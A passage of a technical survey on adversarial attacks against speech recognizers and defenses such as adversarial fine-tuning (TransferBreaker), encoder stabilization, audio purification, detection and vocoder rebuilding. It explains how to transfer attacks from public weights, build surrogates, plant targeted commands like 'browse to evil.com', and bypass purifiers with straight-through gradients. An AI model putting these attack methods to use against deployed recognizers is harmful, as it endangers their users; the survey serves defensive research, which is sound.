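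The researchers mainly warn against using the CTC output for the final transcript. Many recognizers add the log-probabilities from CTC and attention, and CTC's predictions tend to be extremely confident. Suppose an attack makes CTC assign 0.9999 to the attacker's word and 0.0001 to the speaker's, while the attention decoder still assigns 0.1 to the attacker's word and 0.9 to the speaker's. With equal weights, the attacker's word wins with a score of −1.15, against −4.66 for the speaker's. It still wins if CTC has a weight of only 0.3.

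Kürzinger and colleagues found that the CTC output offset some errors under attack, but their attack targeted only the attention decoder. In the newer experiments, the attack also used the CTC loss whenever CTC contributed to the transcript. Using CTC only for training removed the weakness.

Dropping CTC from decoding may also have weakened the attack. The researchers computed the attack only on the outputs that produced the transcript, so it left out the CTC loss when the model decoded without CTC. A white-box attacker could still use a CTC output to push the encoder toward the target sentence, then switch to the attention decoder. If the weights of the CTC output were secret, the attacker could train a new one on the same encoder. The researchers didn't try this, so the last three rows of the table may overstate the models' robustness.

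The attack was also still making progress when it ended. Between 1,500 and 2,000 steps, the target WER of the best model fell from 73.7% to 67.0%. By interpolation from the published figures, an attack against attention alone needed about 1,200 steps to get equally close to the target, so multi-task learning less than doubled the number of steps required.

On clean speech, it did have an advantage over adversarial training. One model that learned attention and accent had a benign WER of 15.9%, compared with 16.6% for attention alone. The researchers mention a similar trend under attack for errors measured against the original speech, but give no figures.

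### Whisper in noise and under attack

Another approach is to train on a large amount of varied speech, in the hope that the recognizer will become robust to everything. OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of speech, of which 438,000 were English, without artificially altering the recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022) compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain transformer trained only on LibriSpeech in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

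The untargeted attack used 200 steps of PGD on 75 recordings. A targeted attack used up to 2,000 steps on 17 recordings, with "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as the target. The table shows the multilingual versions of Whisper. White noise at 0 dB has as much energy as the speech.

| Model (millions of parameters) | Benign WER | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB | Targeted success (mean SNR) |
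|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain (165) | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 100% (37 dB) |
| Whisper tiny (39) | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 82% (36.6 dB) |
| Whisper base (74) | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 76% (35.1 dB) |
| Whisper small (244) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 53% (32.0 dB) |
| Whisper medium (769) | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 65% (29.5 dB) |
| Whisper large (1,550) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82% (26.6 dB) |

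Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are the most useful comparison because they have similar sizes and benign WERs. In white noise, Whisper small had a WER of 52%, against 89% for the SpeechBrain model, but under PGD the two were almost equal. Whisper's huge training set made it much more resistant to random noise but hardly more resistant to this attack. For every Whisper model in the table, PGD at 40 dB raised WER slightly more than white noise with 100 times its amplitude.

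Larger Whisper models did much better under PGD. At 40 dB, the WER fell from 96% for the smallest model to 34% for the largest. This drop is bigger than the one Nafez and colleagues got from adversarial training, but the Whisper models faced quieter noise. 200 PGD steps may also be too few to attack a deep network, which could explain some of the difference between model sizes. The targeted attack succeeded equally often on the smallest and largest models, although it needed noise 10 dB louder for the largest. Whatever the cause, a fair test of adversarial training has to compare models of the same size.

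Whisper is easier to fool with targeted attacks than it initially appeared. Olivier and Raj traced the difficulty with Carlini and Wagner's method to the first token of the transcript, which was especially hard to change. They doubled that token's weight in the loss and used the modified attack for all their results. The English-only models then produced the target transcript in 76% to 100% of attempts, at SNRs of about 39 to 41 dB.

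The paper suggests that multilingual training may explain the lower success rates in the table. This is possible, but the gap between the small and large models is 9 successes against 14, out of 17 recordings. The attack may also need further changes for some models. The paper's rule was to count an attack as successful only above 30 dB SNR, yet the average SNRs for the two largest models are below that.

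The reported SNR is also doubtful for their PGD attacks that cap the noise in each sample. They report an average of 49 dB for a cap of 0.0015, but for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, this cap allows an SNR as low as 30 dB. The capped attack also did more damage to every model than PGD at 40 dB, which would be odd if its noise were about a third as strong. The 35 and 40 dB figures are more reliable because the attack enforced those limits directly.

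Multilingual Whisper models are also vulnerable because they identify the language before transcribing, so an attacker can target this simple classifier instead of the transcript. With 30 PGD steps at 45 dB, Olivier and Raj made the medium model mistake one language for another. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which have little training data, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and the wrong language. Italian, which has much more data, was less affected. A single 30-second perturbation, computed from 70 recordings, raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in all the languages they tested, at an SNR of almost 40 dB.

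### Pretrained encoders as surrogates

Wav2Vec2 relies on self-supervised pretraining, which uses speech without transcripts. The network learns to match a description of each short piece of audio with one that also accounts for the surrounding audio. A developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller amount of transcribed speech.

This saves transcription work but can help an attacker who doesn't have the final weights. In their comparison of seven recognizers, Olivier and Raj computed attacks on one model and tried them on another. The untargeted attacks in the table had an SNR of 25 dB.

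| Surrogate | Target | Untargeted attack: ground-truth WER | Targeted attack: target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CTC | Recurrent, attention | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent, CTC | Transformer, attention | 34% | 108% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 large | 46% | 91% |
| Wav2Vec2 large | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

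The two smaller Wav2Vec2 models started from the same pretrained encoder, and attacks transferred between them very well. Even targeted attacks built on one model made the other transcribe about half of the attacker's sentence, which the researchers believed nobody had achieved between speech recognizers before.

An attacker doesn't even need a finished recognizer. Olivier and Raj also attacked the public pretrained encoder directly, with noise that pushed its output $c$ as far as possible from its output for the clean recording:

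$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|c(x+\delta)-c(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Creating the noise requires neither a transcript nor any knowledge of the fine-tuning. At 20 dB, the noise raised the WER of the two fine-tuned models to 82% and 96%. At 30 dB, their WER was still 29% and 49%. The large Wav2Vec2, which has different weights, stayed at 10% even at 20 dB, and none of the models without this pretraining exceeded 24%.

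Shared weights probably explain most of this transfer. The large model shares only its design and style of pretraining with the smaller ones, and attacks between them worked less well. Nafez and colleagues' attacks on the public Whisper, which had no self-supervised pretraining, also worked on fine-tuned copies, which supports this explanation. A company that fine-tunes a public model may therefore get little protection from keeping the new weights secret.

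## Fine-tuning large pretrained speech models for robustness

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, and almost no developer could afford to repeat that training with attacks computed at every update. Developers instead start from the public weights and add the attacks during fine-tuning, on tens or hundreds of hours of speech. They do the same with Wav2Vec2, HuBERT, WavLM and other encoders pretrained on untranscribed speech.

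Starting from a public model creates two problems. The developer chose the model for its accuracy on ordinary speech, which adversarial training tends to reduce. The original weights also stay public, so an attacker can use them as a surrogate for the fine-tuned model. But the defender can also use the original model, keeping a frozen copy as a fixed reference for the internal representations that clean speech should produce.

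Earlier projects fine-tuned pretrained recognizers for related purposes. *Self-Supervised Fine-Tuning of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems against Signal Processing Attacks* (2024) combines fine-tuning with a network that detects attacks. Dai and colleagues used adversarial examples to make Whisper more accurate in Cantonese.

### Attacks computed on the public weights

Nafez and colleagues consider an attacker who knows which public model a company fine-tuned. The attacker computes untargeted noise on the public model and adds it to the audio that the company's recognizer will receive. The attacker can't see the fine-tuned weights and never sends the company's system a test recording.

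The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Whisper (medium and large-v3-turbo), a large multilingual Wav2Vec2, and MMS-1B, a CTC model from a family that covers more than 1,000 languages. They trained each model separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with about 30 hours of Common Voice speech for each language, which gave 12 recognizers. The recognizers' average WER was 16.4% on unattacked speech and 92.6% under attacks from the public models at an SNR of 27 dB.

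*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes poor transfer as a common weakness of attacks computed on a single model. Fine-tuned copies of the same model are an exception, as Olivier and Raj had found for Wav2Vec2. Fine-tuning on more data hardly improves robustness. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30, WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

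Whisper and the CTC models fail differently. Whisper's decoder may start repeating itself or write fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late became a subtitle credit followed by "thanks for watching". A reader who sees only that transcript can't tell that it is wrong. The CTC models usually break words into misspelled fragments, which are easier to notice.

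### Training on attacks from the public model

Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning computes noise on the current weights of the model being trained. Nafez and colleagues first tried a simpler method, which computes the noise on the frozen public model and trains the new model to transcribe the noisy audio correctly. The developer therefore trains on the same attacks that an outsider can compute from the public model.

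A first-order approximation shows what this gains and what it misses. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss with respect to the audio, and $b$ the gradient of the public model's loss. With a cap of $\varepsilon$ per sample, the two kinds of noise raise the fine-tuned model's loss by about

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|}_{\text{noise from its own weights}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\varepsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(b_i)}_{\text{noise from the public model}} .$$

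Reducing the first sum requires making the model less sensitive to every sample, but the second sum can be small even if the model is very sensitive. For example, if a recording has two samples, with $b=(2,-1)$ and $g=(1,1)$, the public model's noise raises the first sample and lowers the second, so its effects on the fine-tuned model cancel out. An attacker with the fine-tuned weights would raise both samples and increase the loss by $2\varepsilon$.

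Nafez and colleagues argue that the narrower goal suits the threat and constrains the model less. Their results support this as long as the attacker uses only the public model. For Whisper medium in Polish, training on attacks generated with the public model gave a WER of 22.4% under such attacks, compared with 44.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. It also reduced accuracy on unattacked speech by less.

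But an attacker who knows about the defense can imitate it. They apply the same training procedure to the public model with their own data, then compute noise on the resulting surrogate. Against this attack, the WER was 57.6%.

### The full TransferBreaker method

TransferBreaker, the complete method, adds two components to deal with such surrogates. For each batch, the program chooses at random between noise from the public model and noise computed on both models together. The combined attack takes ten steps. At step $j$, it adds the following direction to a running average and moves each sample according to the sign of that average:

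$$(1-w_j)\frac{b}{\|b\|_1}+w_j\frac{g}{\|g\|_1},\qquad w_j=0.05\,j .$$

At first, the public model almost entirely determines the noise, but by the last step both models have equal weight. The aim is noise that harms both, since a surrogate built from the public model is likely to share those weaknesses.

The second component is a penalty on the encoder's output. If $h(x+\delta)$ is the fine-tuned encoder's output for attacked speech and $h_b(x)$ the public encoder's output for the clean recording, each with $d$ numbers, the full loss is

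$$L(x,y)+4\,L(x+\delta,y)+\frac{2.5}{d}\big\|h(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

If both outputs came from the model being trained, it could minimize the penalty by producing the same output for all speech. The frozen reference prevents this. Using the trained model's own clean output as the target and blocking gradients through it also prevents the shortcut, but it worked less well. For Whisper in Polish, WER under attacks from the public model was 28.4% without a penalty, 26.6% with the model's own output as the reference, and 24.2% with the frozen reference.

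Averaged over the 12 recognizers, TransferBreaker compares with the alternatives as follows.

| Fine-tuning | Benign WER | WER under attacks from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The method also worked with very little data. With about 2.5 hours of Finnish speech, expanded with ordinary data augmentation, TransferBreaker lowered Whisper's WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% but raised its WER on benign audio from 15.8% to 17.6%.

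TransferBreaker recovers some of the lost accuracy in poor recording conditions. After strong telephone compression, the Polish Whisper model had a WER of 15.6% with TransferBreaker and 17.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. In babble noise the two were about equal, at 13.2% and 12.9% respectively.

### When the attacker knows more

The 27.8% figure applies only when the attacker uses just the public model. Nafez and colleagues also tested surrogates and white-box attacks. The table gives the WERs for Whisper medium in Polish.

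| Fine-tuning | No attack | Public model | Surrogate | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Attacks from the public model only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

TransferBreaker's large advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning disappears in the white-box test. Across Whisper and Wav2Vec2 in Polish and Portuguese, its white-box WER was between 54.5% and 61.0%, always within 0.6 points of the standard method's. Nafez and colleagues describe this as broad white-box robustness, but a WER above 50% is still high, even though it improves on an undefended model.

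The surrogate results matter most for a company that keeps its weights secret. Averaged over three models in Polish and Portuguese, WER under the surrogate attack was 43.1% for TransferBreaker and 45.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning, a small gain given that TransferBreaker takes 1.8 times as long to train.

Building a surrogate also requires few resources. The attacker in these tests used public audiobook recordings rather than the company's data, and could probably train the surrogate in about a day on one consumer graphics card. A company whose defense is publicly known should therefore expect error rates closer to 44% than to 24%.

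A better surrogate makes the attack stronger. An attack using a surrogate trained on the same data as the target, with only the random seed changed, raised Whisper's WER in Polish to 48.6%. This is 9 points below the white-box result, so keeping the weights secret provides some protection.

The test attack was reasonably strong but not the strongest. Nafez and colleagues tried seven others on TransferBreaker, all computed on the public models. For each of three models in each of two languages, at least one of the seven did more damage than their own attack, by 1.4 to 3.6 points. An attack on six versions of the surrogate at once raised WER by about 2 points. These differences are too small to change the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, but they are as large as TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning under surrogate attacks.

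All of these attacks were untargeted and digital, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

### Consistent attention in the vulnerable layers

TransferBreaker stabilizes only the encoder's final output. Wang, Wu and Liu (2026) choose the layers to stabilize by measuring where an attack does the most damage. They call the technique "vulnerable attention consistency regularization".

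They locate the vulnerable layers with centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two sets of internal features are. They then add two penalties to the fine-tuning, one that limits the divergence in attention and one that encourages the features to stay similar.

Protecting Whisper's attention from noise makes sense because if noise moves the decoder's attention to a different part of the recording, the decoder can transcribe from the wrong position even when the encoder's vectors have barely changed. A penalty on the encoder's output alone wouldn't directly prevent this.

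Fine-tuning is meant to make large pretrained models robust without the large loss of accuracy that developers have accepted in smaller models. However, the experiments mostly use Whisper and LibriSpeech's English audiobooks, so they don't establish that the method works in other languages or on noisy recordings, where a pretrained model is often most useful.

### Making the encoder robust before choosing a task

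TransferBreaker and the attention method need transcripts, and a developer has to repeat the training for each new recognizer. Mousavi and colleagues instead make the encoder robust once, using unlabeled speech, and then reuse it to recognize keywords, intents, speakers and emotions. All four are classification tasks rather than transcription.

After the robustness training, the encoder's weights stay fixed. For each task, the developer averages every layer's output over time, learns how much weight to give each layer, and trains a linear classifier on the weighted mixture $z(x)$. An attack moves this mixture, and the classifier changes its answer only if the mixture crosses the boundary to another class. The answer is therefore safe whenever

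$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2<m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the distance from the clean mixture to the nearest boundary. The developer can make the movement smaller or the distance larger, and the method does both in turn.

**Reducing the movement.** For a recording of $T$ frames with $D$ features each, the movement of layer $\ell$ is

$$d_\ell=\frac{1}{TD\,\sigma_\ell^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^\ell(x+\delta)-h_t^\ell(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

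Dividing by $\sigma_\ell^2$, the layer's typical squared feature size in the original model, makes the layers comparable. The training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}e^{\beta d_\ell}\Big)+0.2\,P(x)\Big],\qquad \beta=30 .$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over the $L$ layers. For two layers with movements of 0.1 and 0.5, it gives 0.48, whereas the average is 0.3. Training therefore focuses mainly on the layer that moves furthest. The term $P(x)$ measures how far the new model's features for clean speech have moved from those of the original model.

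Mousavi and colleagues trained each encoder for three epochs on 100 hours of Common Voice, without using the transcripts. They approximated the inner maximum with ten PGD steps at an SNR of 30 dB.

Removing the clean-speech term lowered average accuracy under attack by 30.3 points and clean accuracy by 18.7 points, even though the mixture moved 93% less under attack than in the original model. An encoder can keep its features stable by discarding the information that distinguishes one recording from another.

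Stabilizing only the final layer isn't enough, because an attack can still change the outputs of the other layers, and the developer doesn't yet know which layers a future task will use. Suppose an attack moves the last layer's output by 0.1 and an earlier layer's by 1.0, and a task averages the two. The average can move by up to 0.55. If the nearest decision boundary is 0.4 away, the answer may change, although a classifier using only the last layer would have been safe at that distance.

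The measurements are consistent with this. Of the three methods compared on the intent task, last-layer training produced the smallest movement in the last layer but the largest in most of the earlier layers.

After training the classifier on clean data, the developer adjusts only the classifier in a second stage to increase the distance $m(x)$ to the decision boundary. The usual loss can fall without moving the boundary, because doubling all the classifier's weights makes it more confident but changes none of its answers. The second stage therefore adds a reward for a smooth approximation of $m(x)$. This stage also needs no attacked recordings.

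### Gains and the remaining gap

The researchers tested large versions of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM on the four tasks, giving 12 combinations of model and task. They ran four white-box attacks on each recording at 30 dB, with 50 steps and two restarts per attack. They counted an answer as robust only if it was correct under all four attacks.

Stabilizing all layers raised robust accuracy by 46.4 percentage points on average, 21.7 points more than last-layer training, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Adjusting the classifier raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for Wav2Vec2.

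| Training | Keyword | Intent | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 / 5.5% | 94.1 / 2.7% | 87.6 / 0.5% | 67.5 / 0.8% |
| Last layer stabilized | 92.5 / 38.2% | 91.2 / 36.1% | 84.1 / 15.6% | 64.8 / 9.8% |
| All layers stabilized | 93.7 / 62.2% | 92.8 / 61.0% | 84.4 / 34.8% | 65.2 / 26.5% |
| All layers, classifier adjusted | 92.3 / 67.4% | 91.6 / 66.7% | 83.6 / 37.7% | 64.0 / 29.6% |
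| Full adversarial training for each task | 91.0 / 82.9% | 90.8 / 77.5% | 82.1 / 53.0% | 62.6 / 38.7% |

The emotion result is weaker than its large gain suggests. With four emotions, a classifier that always predicted the most common one, regardless of the audio, would be right at least 25% of the time under any attack.

Full adversarial training, which updates the whole encoder for each task, is still more robust, by 15.5 points on keywords. Training only the classifier on attacked recordings raised robust accuracy from 67.4% to 71.8%, which leaves a gap of about 11 points unless the developer also adapts the encoder to the task.

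The reusable encoder saves computing time only for a developer with several tasks. Stabilizing it took 18.9 hours on one graphics card, and adjusting each classifier took 0.37 hours. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task. For a single task, full training is faster and more robust. With two tasks the times are close, and with ten the reusable encoder takes about 23 hours instead of 107.

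### From classification to transcription

A stable encoder might also help a speech recognizer, but the safety condition doesn't directly apply to one, because the classifiers average each layer's features over the whole recording. In a three-second command with 150 frames, noise that moves a single frame's features by 15 units moves the average by only 0.1. That may not affect a keyword classifier, but a CTC recognizer chooses a symbol at every frame and could get that part of the word wrong.

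The training objective measures movement frame by frame, which is closer to what transcription needs. But it averages the squared movements over the recording, so a few frames can still move a long way. Training a recognizer would require limiting how far the worst frames move, or using attacks aimed at the transcript itself.

The closest evidence from transcription comes from TransferBreaker, where adding a penalty on the encoder's output lowered WER under attacks from the public model by 1.7 to 4.7 points in nine combinations of model and language. TransferBreaker also trained these models on attacked speech with correct transcripts, so the result doesn't show how much stabilizing the encoder alone would help a recognizer.

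## Cleaning the audio before recognition

Input purification processes each recording before recognition and is meant to remove any attack while keeping the speech. It doesn't change the recognizer's weights. Joshi and colleagues' denoiser is one example, but they trained it on attacks computed through the recognizer. Developers build most purifiers without computing any attacks, so one purifier can serve many recognizers and languages, including recognizers they cannot retrain.

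Cleaning the audio is a plausible defense because many attacks are fragile. A little random noise stopped Carlini and Wagner's first adversarial examples. But a purifier has to preserve the differences between words, so it always lets some changes through. An attacker who knows the purifier can look for noise that passes through it and still misleads the recognizer. The defense is useful only if that noise has to be much louder than it would be without the purifier.

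### What simple processing removes

MP3 compression removes much of the noise that an attacker hides below the masking threshold, but not the noise above it. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) shaped their noise so that compression would preserve it, and concluded that compression is not a reliable defense. Quantization rounds each audio sample to one of a few levels, which removes changes too small to alter the rounded value. A low-pass filter or a lower sampling rate removes high frequencies, which carry little of the speech.

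An attacker can respond to a filter by putting all the noise into the frequencies that remain. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) trained the hybrid recognizer Kaldi on speech limited to different frequency bands and attacked each version. Narrowing the band from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz reduced successful attacks from 18 to 11 out of 20. The noise in the successful attacks was hardly any louder, with a segmental SNR of 7.3 dB instead of 7.8 dB.

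*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests five simple methods of cleaning audio before it reaches a spoken-digit classifier: two kinds of smoothing, downsampling, a low-pass filter and a band-pass filter. A 100-step PGD attack with perturbations capped at 0.002 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1% with each method, the same as with no defense.

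### Attacking through a rounding step

To attack a purifier $g$ and a recognizer together, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss on $g(x)$ with respect to the original audio $x$. If the purifier is a neural network, the chain rule gives this gradient exactly. If the purifier rounds the audio, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because the output of rounding stays flat between jumps.

Suppose a sample has the value 0.31, the defender rounds to the nearest tenth, and the recognizer outputs the attacker's word once the value it receives exceeds 0.33. Without rounding, a single step of 0.025 takes the sample to 0.335, and the attack succeeds. With rounding, 0.335 becomes 0.3, and the attack fails. The exact gradient is zero because a slightly higher or lower sample would also round to 0.3, so PGD has no direction to follow.

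The straight-through gradient solves this problem. The attacker rounds the sample as the defender would, computes the recognizer's gradient at the rounded value, and applies it to the original sample as if the rounding had not happened:

$$\nabla_x L\big(g(x)\big)\approx\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

The recognizer's gradient at 0.3 shows that a higher value would help, so the attacker raises the sample again. This second step of 0.025 takes it to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, and the attack succeeds. Because of the rounding, the attacker needs twice as much noise, an increase of 6 dB.

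Rounding can also amplify an attack. Adding 0.003 to a sample at 0.348 makes it round to 0.4 instead of 0.3. With 6-bit audio, the levels are about 0.03 apart. If the samples are spread evenly between levels, an attacker who can change each sample by at most 0.001 can push about 6% of them over a rounding boundary. That is about 3,000 samples in a three-second command, and the rounded value of each changes by about 0.03.

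The straight-through gradient is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In BPDA, the attacker runs the real purifier forward but computes the gradient through a differentiable stand-in. The identity function is a good stand-in for rounding because rounding keeps the output close to the input. For processing that changes the waveform more, the attacker may need a stand-in that imitates each step.

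### Detecting attacks instead of repairing the audio

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects attacks by transcribing each recording twice, once as received and once after a simple transformation, and flagging it if the two transcripts differ too much. The transformation should disrupt an attack but leave the transcript of ordinary speech largely unchanged.

They tried five transformations on 100 Common Voice clips. Three were quantization to 6 bits, downsampling, and a filter that weakens very low and high frequencies. The fourth converts the audio to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, discards the phase (the timing of the waves at each frequency), and estimates a new waveform from the spectrogram. The fifth, linear predictive coding, models the vocal tract in each 25-millisecond window with 20 numbers and rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through that model.

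An adaptive attacker has to make the transcripts of both the original and the cleaned audio match the target sentence, so the attack minimizes the sum of the two losses. Attacks that used a straight-through gradient defeated quantization and filtering while adding only quiet noise. They failed against the mel and vocal-tract methods, so Hussain and colleagues built differentiable approximations of those methods. The table shows how often the detector classified recordings correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The attack ran for 5,000 steps against DeepSpeech.

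| Transformation | Attacker unaware of the defense | Adaptive, cap 0.015 | Adaptive, cap 0.03 | Adaptive, cap 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 100% | 50% | – | – |
| Quantization | 98.5% | 50% | – | – |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | – | – |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 95.5% | 84% | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 72.5% | 50% |

All five methods looked nearly perfect until the attacker adapted to them. Even then, the mel and vocal-tract methods forced the attacker to use much louder noise, with a peak only 15 to 17 dB below that of the speech, compared with 45 dB for an undefended recognizer. Part of this margin may come from the attack's imperfect gradient approximations, since the result had already changed once when the researchers replaced the straight-through gradient with a better one.

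False alarms are a problem for any detector. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Hussain and colleagues recommend the mel method partly because it detected the most attacks at very low false alarm rates. Detecting an attack also doesn't recover what the speaker said, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can still succeed.

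### Removing what people can't hear

Dompteur is based on the observation that recognizers use sounds people can't hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues compute the masking threshold $H$ for each recording and delete every time-frequency point whose level is below $H+\Phi$. With $\Phi=0$, the filter deletes only sounds that are inaudible according to the hearing model. Higher values also delete quiet sounds that people can hear. A second filter keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz.

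Filtering the input of an ordinary Kaldi model raised its word error rate (WER) from 5.9% to 8.7%, so the model had been relying on some of the sound that the filter removed. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore trained a new model on filtered speech, and its WER was 6.1%. Their system, Dompteur, changes the model's weights as well as its input, but its training involves no attacks.

The adaptive attack used gradients computed through both filters and was designed to make the model output "send secret financial report". The researchers ran it on 50 recordings with four step sizes and up to 2,000 steps, and kept the quietest successful attack for each recording.

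| System | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

Deleting only inaudible sound barely hindered the attack. It still succeeded every time, with noise 2.4 dB louder than against ordinary Kaldi. Most of the protection came from also deleting audible sound, which affects accuracy. At $\Phi=14$, WER on clean speech was 7.8%.

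The paper's introduction reports that Dompteur remains accurate while forcing attackers to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. That figure is the difference in noise between the masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi and the attacks at $\Phi=12$, where only two attacks succeeded, so it is weak evidence about a typical recording. In a listening test, however, 355 people easily told attacks on Dompteur from both clean clips and attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

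Less reassuringly, the attack may also fail at high $\Phi$ because it sets the gradient to zero wherever the filter deletes a time-frequency point. Louder noise could lift that point above the threshold and back into the recognizer's input, but a zero gradient doesn't direct the attack to add it. Larger step sizes succeeded more often, which is consistent with small steps getting stuck. An attack that uses a straight-through gradient for the deletion step would test this explanation.

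### Rebuilding speech with a vocoder

A vocoder is a network that generates a waveform from a compact description of speech. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* used one called WaveGAN, trained on 100,000 clean utterances. It computes the log-mel spectrogram of the incoming audio and generates new speech from it. This removes whatever the spectrogram doesn't record, along with details that clean speech rarely contains. But recognizers rely on much the same spectral information, so noise that changes the spectrogram may survive.

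The researchers defended DeepSpeech 2, a recurrent CTC model, and Espresso, a transformer with an attention decoder, both trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Besides the vocoder, they tested adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the audio at recognition. A tenth of that noise level had little effect, and ten times that level made both recognizers useless. They also tested training on speech with random noise of up to 0.3.

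The table gives ground-truth WER under PGD-7 with a cap of 0.01, then both error rates under Qin and colleagues' masked attack. All tests used 100 utterances.

| System | Benign WER | PGD-7 | Masked attack: ground-truth WER | Masked attack: target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 97.5% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| + noise at recognition | 20.9% | 90.6% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| + noise in training | 13.2% | 87.5% | 97.2% | 82.6% |
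| + noise in both | 14.7% | 85.6% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| + vocoder | 14.1% | 38.4% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| + vocoder, noise in training | 17.0% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| Same, vocoder and recognizer attacked jointly | 17.5% | 76.7% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso | 4.4% | 22.6% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| + noise at recognition | 11.9% | 33.3% | 103.0% | 24.7% |
| + noise in training | 5.6% | 18.1% | 99.7% | 12.6% |
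| + noise in both | 5.6% | 15.9% | 98.7% | 26.4% |
| + vocoder | 5.3% | 19.6% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| + vocoder, noise in training | 5.2% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

Adding random noise to the audio at recognition time kept many of the attacker's sentences out of DeepSpeech's transcripts, but the transcripts also lost the speaker's words. Espresso still transcribed most of the attacker's sentence. The noise also nearly doubled DeepSpeech's errors on clean speech and almost tripled Espresso's, unless the models had been trained with noise.

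The vocoder looks far better. With noise in training, it reduced Espresso's ground-truth WER under the masked attack from 103% to 16%. Adding noise at recognition as well raised the WER slightly, to 18.3%.

These figures assume that the attacker ignores the vocoder. When the researchers computed the attack through the vocoder and DeepSpeech together, ground-truth WER under the masked attack rose from 37% to 98%, almost as high as with no defense. The defense also lost about two thirds of its gain under PGD-7. Target WER stayed at 93%, which the researchers count as a partial success. However, the attack ran for only about 125 steps, which is enough to fool DeepSpeech alone but may be too few to fool both networks together.

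The joint attack wasn't run on Espresso because it would have taken too much computation. The best result in the table, 15.8%, therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't account for the vocoder.

The vocoder also distorted clean speech in ways that DeepSpeech transcribed poorly. Training DeepSpeech on speech that had passed through the vocoder, along with added noise, lowered its benign WER from 17.0% to 11.3%. This fixes most of the problem but loses the convenience of leaving the recognizer unchanged.

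Espresso's low WER under PGD-7 is misleading too. A single FGSM step with the same cap raised the WER to 65%, nearly three times the figure under PGD-7. When the researchers retrained Espresso without label smoothing, which makes a model less certain of its answers, PGD-7 raised the WER to 59% and FGSM raised it to only 22%. The masked attack worked on both versions, so label smoothing apparently made the gradients harder to use without making the model much safer.

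### Neural codecs in 2026

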